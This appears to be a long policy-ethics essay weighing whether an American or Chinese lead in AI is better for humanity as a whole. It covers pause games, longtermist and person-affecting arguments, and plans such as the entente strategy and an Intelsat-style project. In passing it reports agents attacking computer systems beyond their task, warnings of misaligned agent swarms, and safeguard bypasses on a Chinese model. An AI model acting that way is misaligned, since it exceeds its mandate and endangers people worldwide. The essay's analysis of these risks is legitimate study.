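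In the model, an American and a Chinese future are fairly close in value. In October 2025, an Australian who supported an American lead examined that gap, asking whether the preference came only from having American friends and a similar culture. They concluded that average welfare under permanent Chinese Communist Party control might be fairly high. A party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech, and superintelligent planners might avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward. The writer admitted that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed in this way.

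On this account, the main loss in such a future would be moral progress. A ruling party with one official ideology would be slow to discover that it was wrong about something important, as earlier societies were about slavery or the status of women. Open societies argue more, and the writer thought they were more likely to extend concern to animals and perhaps to digital minds, which might greatly outnumber people. The worry is about China's system of government rather than Chinese values, since Taiwan shares much of China's culture and has become a liberal democracy.

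If that is right, the gap could be very large. But the evidence for it is mostly the writer's impression of where past moral ideas came from, and an American-led future would be open only if America stays open. One person who replied slightly preferred a Chinese-led future despite a family history with the Party, partly because Western government might not survive AGI either. Other impartialists would also resist the assessment's utilitarian reasoning, which gives the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans little weight in the long run because they would be a tiny share of trillions of people. A contractualist, for example, would ask whether the Uyghurs could reasonably reject that reasoning.

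In June 2026, the essayist who compared America to a tow truck questioned a different input, the assumption that America would be the safer builder. The essayist argued that China's ruling party, obsessed with keeping power, should see a rogue AI as a rival and might be quicker than Washington to shut one down. The essayist also noted that China has refused advanced Nvidia chips to build up its own industry, and that its courts have protected workers from being replaced by AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China.

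These facts suggest that Beijing will accept slower AI for the sake of other goals, but they do not show that it would recognise a dangerous system in time. The essay itself raises the Chernobyl problem, in which officials in authoritarian states hide bad news from their superiors. A worried engineer in China would have to warn the Party privately and hope that somebody listened. The essay also grants that American laboratories put more work into safety.

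Even if it is right about China, the difference in caution decides which country should lead only when the two futures are close in value. If an American-led future is worth 0.75 and a Chinese-led one 0.45, an American lead with a 15 percent extinction risk is worth 0.64, more than even a perfectly safe Chinese lead. If the values are 0.625 and 0.575, and the American risk is still 15 percent, China would be the better leader if its own risk were below about 8 percent.

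### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Many people who think racing isn't good for the world still expect states to race, because each would gain by continuing if the other stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a race is not inevitable.

In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, which costs both states C. (They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers.) A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

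C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

Here σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, a little extra speed nearly guarantees victory.

When two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. It will pause instead only if C is above 1.59, meaning that it would lose more than 1.59 times as much from catastrophe as it would gain from victory. If its rival is racing, it will pause only if C is above 8.86. Between those values, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, but race if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust, since diplomacy and inspection could lead both to pause. Below 1.59 both race, and above 8.86 both pause, whatever the other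 does.

Smaller prizes make pausing easier. If W is 0.7, the lower threshold falls to 0.81. A lead makes the two states' interests diverge. If the leading state has a 73 percent chance of winning when both pause, it will join a pause once C is above 0.39, but the state behind it will not join until C reaches 2.79.

All these thresholds assume that each government cares only about itself. The payoffs can also be used to work out what happens if each government gives weight to the rival's people, assuming the two populations are equal in size.

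| Weight on the rival's people, relative to its own | Cost of catastrophe (C) above which a state joins a pause |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.62 or more | pauses at any cost |

A government that counts its own citizens double, a fairly moderate national priority, needs only an eighth as much fear of catastrophe as a purely selfish one to decide against racing. If it weighs everyone equally, winning has no net value because one side's gain is the other's loss, so racing only adds danger. Including people in third countries strengthens this result, because they would share the catastrophe but not the winner's advantage.

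That conclusion assumes the world is equally well off whoever wins. A power that thinks it would lead better can disagree, and we can test its case by putting the earlier values into the same game, with extinction worth 0.

| | Futures worth 0.75 and 0.45 | Futures worth 0.625 and 0.575 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Only the better power races | 0.603 | 0.539 |
| Only the better power pauses | 0.450 | 0.514 |
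| Both race | 0.510 | 0.510 |

With the wide gap, an impartial government that really is the better one should race if its rival races, and is almost indifferent if its rival pauses. With the narrow gap, it should pause whatever its rival does. But each government may believe that it is the better one and the gap is wide. If both act on that belief, the result is 0.510, compared with 0.600 for a joint pause.

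The game simplifies a great deal by assuming that pausing removes all the danger, that the contest ends as soon as somebody wins, and that each state behaves like a single person. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would raise C. Most of their evidence, such as the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, dates from 2023 and 2024. An American president who calls safety warnings a hoax presumably assigns C a low value.

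### Can bad values last as long as extinction?

The trade-off assumes that a bad leader does lasting damage. Nick Bostrom suggested a rule called Maxipok, under which people who want to do impartial good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Somebody who followed it would never accept a higher risk of extinction to get a better leader.

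Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the Maxipok rule with an example. Suppose terrorists have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone with engineered diseases, and a strong world government could reduce that to zero. But the government would entrench some authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent worse for as long as it lasts. The expected value of the future is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government.

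Forethought separates an action's effect on the chance of catastrophe from its effect on the value of the future without one:

change in expected value = (change in S) × (old F) + (new S) × (change in F)

Suppose a race lowers the chance of survival by 5 points, to 85%, and raises the better power's chance of leading by 20 points. If humanity survives, the future is worth 0.75 under the better power and 0.45 under the other, with an average of 0.60 before the race. The added danger changes expected value by −0.05 × 0.60, or −0.030. The 20-point shift in leadership raises the average value of survival by 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.06, which contributes 0.85 × 0.06, or +0.051. The net effect is +0.021, but only the loss counts under maxipok.

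The rule would be safe if nearly all surviving civilisations ended up about equally good. Bostrom has suggested that many decent civilisations might converge on the best course over time if they start close enough to it. Intuitively, there is also a limit to how good a future can be. If a hundred billion people lived in freedom, peace and great happiness, few of us would accept near-certain extinction for a small chance of something even better. If that world is already close to the limit, American and Chinese futures might both get near it, and the difference between them would be too small to justify any serious risk.

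Forethought finds neither argument convincing. A permanent dictator might shut out moral arguments, as Moorhouse and MacAskill warned. Groups with different aims might also divide up the resources of space, and the future could then be anywhere from very good to worthless. These replies show that the future could be bad even if humanity survives, but they don't establish that a future led by one of the two leading powers would be much better than a future led by the other.

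Another defence of Maxipok is that only extinction has lasting effects. Regimes fall and values change, so the identity of the first leader may hardly matter in a thousand years. The calculation can account for this. If the difference between the two powers has only a 50 percent chance of lasting, the expected gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the race has to add about 24 points instead of 12.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) replies that AI could remove the usual causes of change. A dominant state could have an AI enforce a constitution, keep copies of that AI in several places, and reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. Rulers might stop ageing, and might design the minds that come after them so that nobody wanted to rebel. A government that could secure itself for only ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those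 twenty to secure forty more. The essay's example of an event with such lasting effects is whether America or China becomes the global hegemon.

This makes it plausible that lock-in could last as long as extinction. But an American government could lock in its mistakes as firmly as a Chinese one, and a good government that turned bad would have the same tools. Restraint may be worth more if lock-in is possible, because it leaves time to find mistakes before anyone makes them permanent.

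The essay also gives reasons to doubt that human extinction would permanently end civilisation. If humans died out and other mammals didn't, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. Together, these possibilities might reduce the value of preventing human extinction by about 75 percent. In the race example, that would lower the threshold from 12 points to about 3.

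But this discount applies much better to a pandemic than to an AI race. An AI that had killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, leaving little room for another intelligent species to evolve on Earth or for aliens to arrive later. That civilisation might have some value or none. Anyone who uses the discount to argue that racing is safer than it seems needs to explain why a rogue AI would leave the universe free for somebody better.

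Longtermists have moved towards taking lock-in seriously. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) suggests several reasons, including more promising work on keeping AI under control and new worries about American government. Hutchinson adds that the causes may be partly sociological and is unsure how much weight to give the change.

### Are the estimates good enough to act on?

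A value of 0.75 for one country's distant future and 0.45 for another's looks more precise than anybody's knowledge could be. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that this rules out comparing options this way at all. On this view, to prefer an action on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that a perfectly informed version of ourselves, able to weigh every consequence, would give it the higher expected value. Our grasp of consequences on that scale is too coarse to provide such a reason, partly because we haven't thought of many of them. DiGiovanni concludes that we should call the options incomparable.

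Suppose we can say only that the supposedly better power's future is somewhere between 0.05 worse and 0.30 better than the other's. A race that adds 20 percentage points to that power's chance of leading is then worth between 0.50 and 0.56, while restraint is worth 0.54. An ordinary decision theorist would take a best guess. At the midpoint of the range, the race is worth 0.53, which slightly favours restraint. DiGiovanni thinks any such choice of a single number is arbitrary and can't break the tie.

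Some critics reply that our hunches are worth following if they are even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that our hunches about the very distant future are untested. This answer may ask too much, since people have to act on poor evidence all the time, and some of that evidence, such as whether a government allows criticism, surely bears on how easy its mistakes will be to correct. Other critics reply that effects we can't foresee should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way those effects point is no reason to think they balance exactly, which seems right.

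The objection undermines the confidence of a government that would risk foreigners' lives today for a difference in value it can barely estimate. But it doesn't show that restraint is right, because if we know too little to compare an American with a Chinese future, we may also know too little to say that humanity's survival makes the universe better. DiGiovanni points out that honesty, compassion and similar norms can still guide us, and that people who set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably attend to nearer ones.

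### If only people alive today count

An impartialist needn't be a longtermist. On a person-affecting view, our choices matter only for how they affect people who exist, and we owe nothing to people who will never be born. Extinction is then terrible because it would kill 8.3 billion people, and the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse.

One might expect this view to favour caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches the opposite result. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everybody then faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once therefore lengthens the average life if

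(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Waiting is often better than either because safety may improve in the meantime, but about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75 percent of humanity a year. In the race example, racing gives each person an 85 percent chance of reaching the new medicine, while restraint gives 90 percent multiplied by the chance of living through the delay. The two are equal when the delay lasts about seven and a half years. A person-affecting impartialist should prefer restraint if the delay is shorter than that, and may prefer a race if it is longer. She doesn't need to estimate Chinese or American values in the year 3000 to make this comparison.

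According to Bostrom, giving more weight to gains for the worst off shortens the optimal wait, because someone dying of cancer, for example, has little to lose from a gamble and much to gain. Discounting future years by 3 percent lengthens the wait. Bostrom often favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, which is hard to do with a rival close behind.

The blog essay *full speed ahead* remarks that the focus on living people is uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism. A longtermist would wait far longer, because a year's delay loses almost nothing compared with the whole of the future. Bostrom explicitly acknowledges this limited focus and left the impersonal analysis for later.

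Even for people alive today, the simple calculation depends on everyone getting the medicine. If only the leading country's citizens got it, and they were 4 percent of humanity, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be about 94 years. A utilitarian who added up life-years could still accept a risk of up to 58 percent, but the Kenyan would be risking her 40 years for no benefit. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Contractualists reject such bargains, and I suspect most utilitarians would doubt the calculation.

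A leader deciding whether to launch may also be acting mainly in their own interest. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* reaches the worrying conclusion that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a leader with ten years left to live would gain from a launch with a 99 percent chance of killing everyone. People in other countries therefore have reason to ask how much a leader cares about strangers' survival and what kind of world that leader would build.

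## The plan for democracies to win, judged impartially

The best-known plan for giving the more benevolent side a lead is the entente strategy, which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, quotes its central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and denying its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries (the carrot). The result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

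Amodei defends the plan as good for humanity. An impartialist therefore has to ask what it offers people outside the coalition and who would make sure they got it, rather than dismiss it as nationalism.

### What outsiders are offered

The benefits offered as the carrot are conditional. Countries would get them "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy", and even the coalition's worst adversaries could have them if they agreed to "give up competing with democracies". Kenya, for example, would have to give political support, and China would have to stop competing with democracies.

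Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The Free World Must Prevail* in the same year. He expected that countries that have superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Once America was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer its adversaries a deal. America would share the peaceful benefits of the technology and stay out of their affairs, and they would accept rules on its safety and spread. Foreigners may value the promise of non-interference more than the shared benefits. But by Aschenbrenner's account, America would make that promise when no other country could enforce it.

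Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in the Washington Post in July 2024 that a democratic vision of AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. He went further than the other two by calling for the global south to have a role in setting international norms, though he didn't say how much voting power it should have. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, instead concerns how the United States should govern its most capable systems (Khan, 2026).

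Amodei has revised his position more than once. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling for a slowdown, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety work without giving up America's lead. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman responded favourably. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a pause and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Washington to keep its export controls while coordinating with Beijing on safety. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay remains the fullest statement of his view.

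Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) sets out the coalition's current terms. Members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Less natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join". These terms are generous to members. For poor countries in general, Amodei says coordination among members "could help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries", for example through faster approval of new drugs.

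None of these offers is binding. The three men hold no public office, and none of them describes a right that a Kenyan could claim if the coalition changed its mind. Governments can change policy quickly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order cited undefined national security concerns and made no exception for citizens of democracies.

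Amodei's 2024 essay compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The comparison suggests how an offer can become an obligation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The nuclear powers have done little about disarmament, but other countries can at least cite a treaty those powers signed.

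### Critics who appeal to the racer's own interest

Most published criticism of the entente strategy needs no impartial premise, because it argues that racing is bad for the country that races.

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose disastrously if either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He also expects that if the West scales up quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners. He would rather have countries go full speed ahead with "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals. Regulators would hold back AGI until its makers could give a numerical safety guarantee, as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001 percent an hour.

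The main reply to Tegmark is that he may overestimate the risk of losing control of AI and underestimate the risk of tyranny. In January, Amodei called misaligned AI a real risk but denied that it was inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. One reader of Tegmark's essay thought the whole dispute depended on how the risks of catastrophe and tyranny compare. They guessed that Amodei put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent. Anyone who believed those odds might race even while agreeing with much of what Tegmark says. The line between tools and AGI has also become harder to draw since 2024, because general-purpose systems sold as coding tools now write most of the code at the major AI companies.

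The racers assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that saw the advantage coming would have reason to attack before the project was finished. It would hold back only if it didn't grasp the stakes, didn't know about the project or expected to win the race itself. But the racers assume that it does grasp the stakes, a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win is a close competitor.

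The same assumptions imply two further dangers. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for others to catch up, which is also when people would find it hardest to control. And whoever controlled the system could escape democratic checks at home, as sanyer also argued in the LessWrong discussion. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a situation much like Roussel and colleagues' world of Trust, where inspection could prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI.

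Other opponents of racing have doubts about the first danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. They still think a government might risk war if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories. The optimism about inspection is less justified now that companies develop frontier and commercial AI together. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing that the American government speed up the development of verification technology so that "mutually distrustful parties" can reach agreements.

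Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that winning the race may not bring domination, partly because spies could copy the winner's work, and that cooperation might secure most of the benefits at far less risk. They also expect a race to bring secrecy, which would make public debate harder. One reply is that a fast enough leader can stay ahead of those who copy its work, as in Davidson's account of growth. Good spies would also make cooperation easier, since a government that can steal a rival's model can probably find out whether the rival is secretly training one.

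Both philosophers also worked with Matthew Rendall on the paper about the triple risk of a race, which responds directly to Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner had argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could "cash in" part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China not starting a war while America pulls ahead, on America then being able to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost, and on Washington wanting a safety regime at that point. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants one.

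The administration's record is now somewhat better than that. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that encourages companies to let in independent evaluators. Rendall and colleagues want governments to go further and share their safety research with rivals. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which stop people from firing nuclear weapons without authority. America did this for its own safety, and states have a similar reason to share AI safety research, since none would gain from a rival losing control of superintelligence.

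Arguments like these are politically valuable because they can persuade an official who cares only about Americans. But they would lose much of their force if engineers found a cheap way to control superintelligence and America's rivals were too weak to strike. Racing would then be fairly safe for the racer, and a Kenyan would have no more say than before. In Tegmark's remedy, America and China adopt safety standards, and he foresees them then "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same. That might well save the Kenyan's life, but it leaves a similar gap, since two governments she didn't elect would write her country's rules.

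### Bearing the risk without a vote

Jordan Ryan argues on behalf of countries outside the coalition in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), a response to Amodei's June essay. An engineered disease or an AI that escaped control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Many developing countries are among the most exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their computer networks have weak defences. Yet Ryan says Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a possible recipient of benefits.

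In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This could harm Kenyans too, since a bank in Nairobi uses the same internet. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, and democratic governments would help set the pace of AI development. Kenyans would benefit from both steps, but they would have no part in deciding how much risk was acceptable. The plan also includes no payment to them for bearing that risk, though Bostrom and colleagues' compensation principle would require policymakers to consider one.

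Ryan wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI. The most exposed states would have a central role in setting testing standards, and a body with broader legitimacy than any single coalition could restrict the most dangerous systems. Defenders of the coalition can answer that this would take too long. Ryan concedes that inspection is hard, recalling that in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of negotiations on checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons. He takes this as a reason to begin early, but it also suggests that the United States might block the result.

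A small group can start an institution that others later join. America and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and countries without nuclear weapons then pressed for the clauses on peaceful technology and disarmament. These countries had some bargaining power because the treaty was of little use unless they signed it. A coalition that already controlled the world's supply of advanced chips would need Kenya's signature much less.

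### Democratic towards whom?

The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 1.1 billion people, or roughly 13 percent of humanity. If all of them joined the coalition, someone behind the veil of ignorance would still have an 87 percent chance of living outside it. With India, the chance would be about 69 percent. That is much lower than the 96 percent under American control alone, and several governments might restrain one another in ways that one government can't restrain itself, but most people would still live outside the coalition.

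When Amodei calls the members democratic, he means how they treat their own voters, and most of the limits he proposes protect those same people. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons because "there is no justification for their use against Americans", and would stop the government from buying Americans' data for mass surveillance. He accepts such weapons for defence against foreign adversaries and gives Ukraine's war with Russia as an example. A Kenyan can agree about Ukraine, but nothing in the plan limits how a member might use such weapons against her. The American constitution did not protect Guatemala's voters in 1954, when the United States helped overthrow their elected government.

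Amodei suggests that large-scale surveillance or propaganda with powerful AI, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, should in some cases count as crimes against humanity. This proposal does cover everyone, because such crimes are equally serious whatever the victim's nationality. It would need a court with authority over the strongest powers, but neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court.

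### Several threats under one name

People who warn of a Chinese victory usually have more than one danger in mind, and an American lead would reduce some of them much more than others.

Repression inside China is the clearest case. Amodei grants that the Chinese people are "most likely to suffer" from it. But their government already runs AI surveillance in Xinjiang and doesn't need the world's best model to continue, so an American lead of a year or two would leave most of this in place. To stop it, the coalition would have to use its power inside China. Amodei does hope that with predominance it could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, but this is a much larger aim than staying ahead. Chip controls also slow AI that might diagnose a Chinese patient's cancer, and an impartialist has to count that loss for 1.4 billion people.

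A lead matters most for preventing conquest. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks advocates mostly assert the danger rather than demonstrate it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. The answer depends mostly on whether being ahead helps a country get further ahead, as it did in most of Sytsma's runaway simulations.

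Careless AI development endangers everyone, including Kenyans. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. When American government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the test results are still worrying. Chinese companies also often release their models for anyone to download, which lets users remove any safeguards. Common safety standards might solve this problem, but a longer American lead would not, because the dangerous models are already behind the frontier.

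Anthropic also fears China's commercial success abroad. In its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese companies supply cheap, "good enough" AI to much of the global south, which gives Beijing influence there. In its good scenario, Chinese companies have few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. A hospital in Nairobi might prefer part of the bad scenario, because with both Chinese and American sellers it could get a lower price and switch if one cut it off. Relying on Chinese data centres has dangers, but so does relying on American ones, as the Commerce Department's order suggests.

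### The defenders' answer

The best defence of the coalition is that restraint might let a worse power take the lead. Amodei argued in January that if every company in the democratic world slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". In the earlier example, this risk justified backing the better power if its rival would otherwise have had more than a one-in-three chance of dominating.

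Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. These figures support the claim that democracies can keep a lead. They also make it less likely that a modest slowdown would immediately end that lead.

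A lead might also give democracies more time for safety. Amodei would slow autocracies down by denying them chips, and democracies could then use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully. This differs from the 2024 plan, which relied on scaling quickly. A country that gets ahead by holding its rival back adds less to the risk of an accident than one that hurries, but it gives the rival a grievance. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a close race, companies would skip safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate.

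But a buffer helps only if the leader uses it for safety. Suppose that seeking the lead adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and that using the buffer for safety would remove 5. Seeking the lead then reduces the overall risk only if the chance that the leader will use the buffer this way is above 40 percent. American companies also race one another. A company that is 18 months ahead of China but only one month ahead of an American competitor has almost no time to spare, so without a common legal framework for these companies, the country's lead may provide no extra time for safety. Amodei accepts that the contest among companies in democracies needs such a framework.

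Someone also has to decide how fast AI can safely advance. Karpf objects to leaving this decision to the industry, noting that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei does want legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. But the officials enforcing the laws would come from the leading country and would probably share the flattering view of their country that is common there.

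Supporters add that a lead gives America leverage over China. The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for Washington to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The resulting policy list includes extending America's lead over China, partly to increase that leverage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that America will need to put pressure on China and would do so by threatening to restrict trade. But he thinks China won't accept any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

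The claim that the lead would be temporary is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's good scenario, in which America's lead is still growing in 2028 and the coalition and the lead keep strengthening each other. Chinese officials who read that have little reason to expect the lead to end. A lead is more useful for bargaining if its holder says in advance what it would give up and when, for example by promising to relax chip controls as inspectors confirm that both sides are keeping to a limit.

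### An Intelsat for AGI

Some proposals try to keep a democratic lead while sharing more of its benefits. William MacAskill has suggested modelling an international AGI project on Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar describe Intelsat's history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members invested in proportion to how much they used the satellites, and their votes depended on their investment, so the American member began with 61 percent of the votes. Other countries gained influence as they joined and used the system more. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival system.

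In the AGI version, a US-led group of democracies would build the most advanced systems together, and each country's share of the votes would again depend largely on its investment. Countries outside the project would receive some of its benefits, which would give them less reason to build competing systems. The plan would appeal to Washington because it would keep the largest say while its allies contributed money, talent and parts of the chip supply chain. The allies would get a real vote instead of a promise that America would consult them.

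A poor country would get much less from the voting. If Kenya invested $50 million in a $500 billion project, it would have 0.01 percent of the votes, although Kenyans are about 0.7 percent of humanity. Intelsat did more for poor countries through its prices than through votes. It charged the same for a satellite link whether the route was busy or quiet, so heavy traffic across the Atlantic helped pay for calls to countries that few people phoned, such as Kenya. An AGI project's founding agreement could include a similar rule, such as a duty to charge a Kenyan clinic no more than it could afford.

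The project would still concentrate power. If it were far ahead, its members together would hold a decisive strategic advantage, and the country hosting the data centres could seize them. Outsiders would be somewhat safer than if one government controlled the project, because members could refuse to approve an attack or expose a secret one. How much safer would depend on whether the other members could stop the United States, which they couldn't do by majority vote if it held most of the votes.

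### Shares for anyone who can buy them

Bostrom's alternative, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), would leave development to companies and encourage people worldwide to own shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies, strengthen their governance and make it harder for any state to confiscate foreigners' shares. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it is more practical than a new international organisation, especially if AGI arrives soon, because stock markets and company law already exist.

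Foreign ownership could also calm an AI race. If Chinese and Indian pension funds owned a large part of America's AI companies, their governments would lose money by sabotaging those companies and gain money when they did well. On paper, even countries that a coalition of democracies would exclude could invest. But American law lets the government block foreign investments on security grounds, and it would be most tempted to block the rivals whose investment would do the most to calm the race.

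Many of the world's poorest people have no savings to invest. Suppose Kenya's pension funds put $1 billion into AI companies worth $10 trillion, and the companies then grew tenfold. The stake would be worth $10 billion, or about $175 for each Kenyan. But most Kenyans work informally and have no pension, so they would own none of this. A woman selling vegetables in Kisumu would gain only if her government taxed the funds' profits and spent the money on her, or if AI companies sold her something useful at a price she could afford.

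| Plan | What she gets if she owns no shares | Her say in how AI is used | What she can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente strategy | Whatever benefits the coalition offers, probably on conditions | None unless her country joins | The coalition's goodwill |
| Intelsat for AGI | Services and other benefits promised to non-members | A tiny vote for her government if it joins and invests | The founding agreement, while its strongest member keeps to it |
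| Open global investment | Cheaper services, and public spending if her government can tax the gains | None | Her own government |

She would do better under either design if some of the shares were reserved for every country in proportion to its population, regardless of how much it could invest. If the AI companies in the last example reserved 10 percent of their shares in this way, Kenya would own 0.07 percent of them, seven times what its pension funds bought. After the tenfold growth, that stake would be worth $70 billion, or more than $1,200 for each Kenyan. The dividends could go to the vegetable seller as well as to people with pensions. But the shares would give Kenya very little control, so she would need a separate rule letting her country object to a dangerous system before somebody switched it on.
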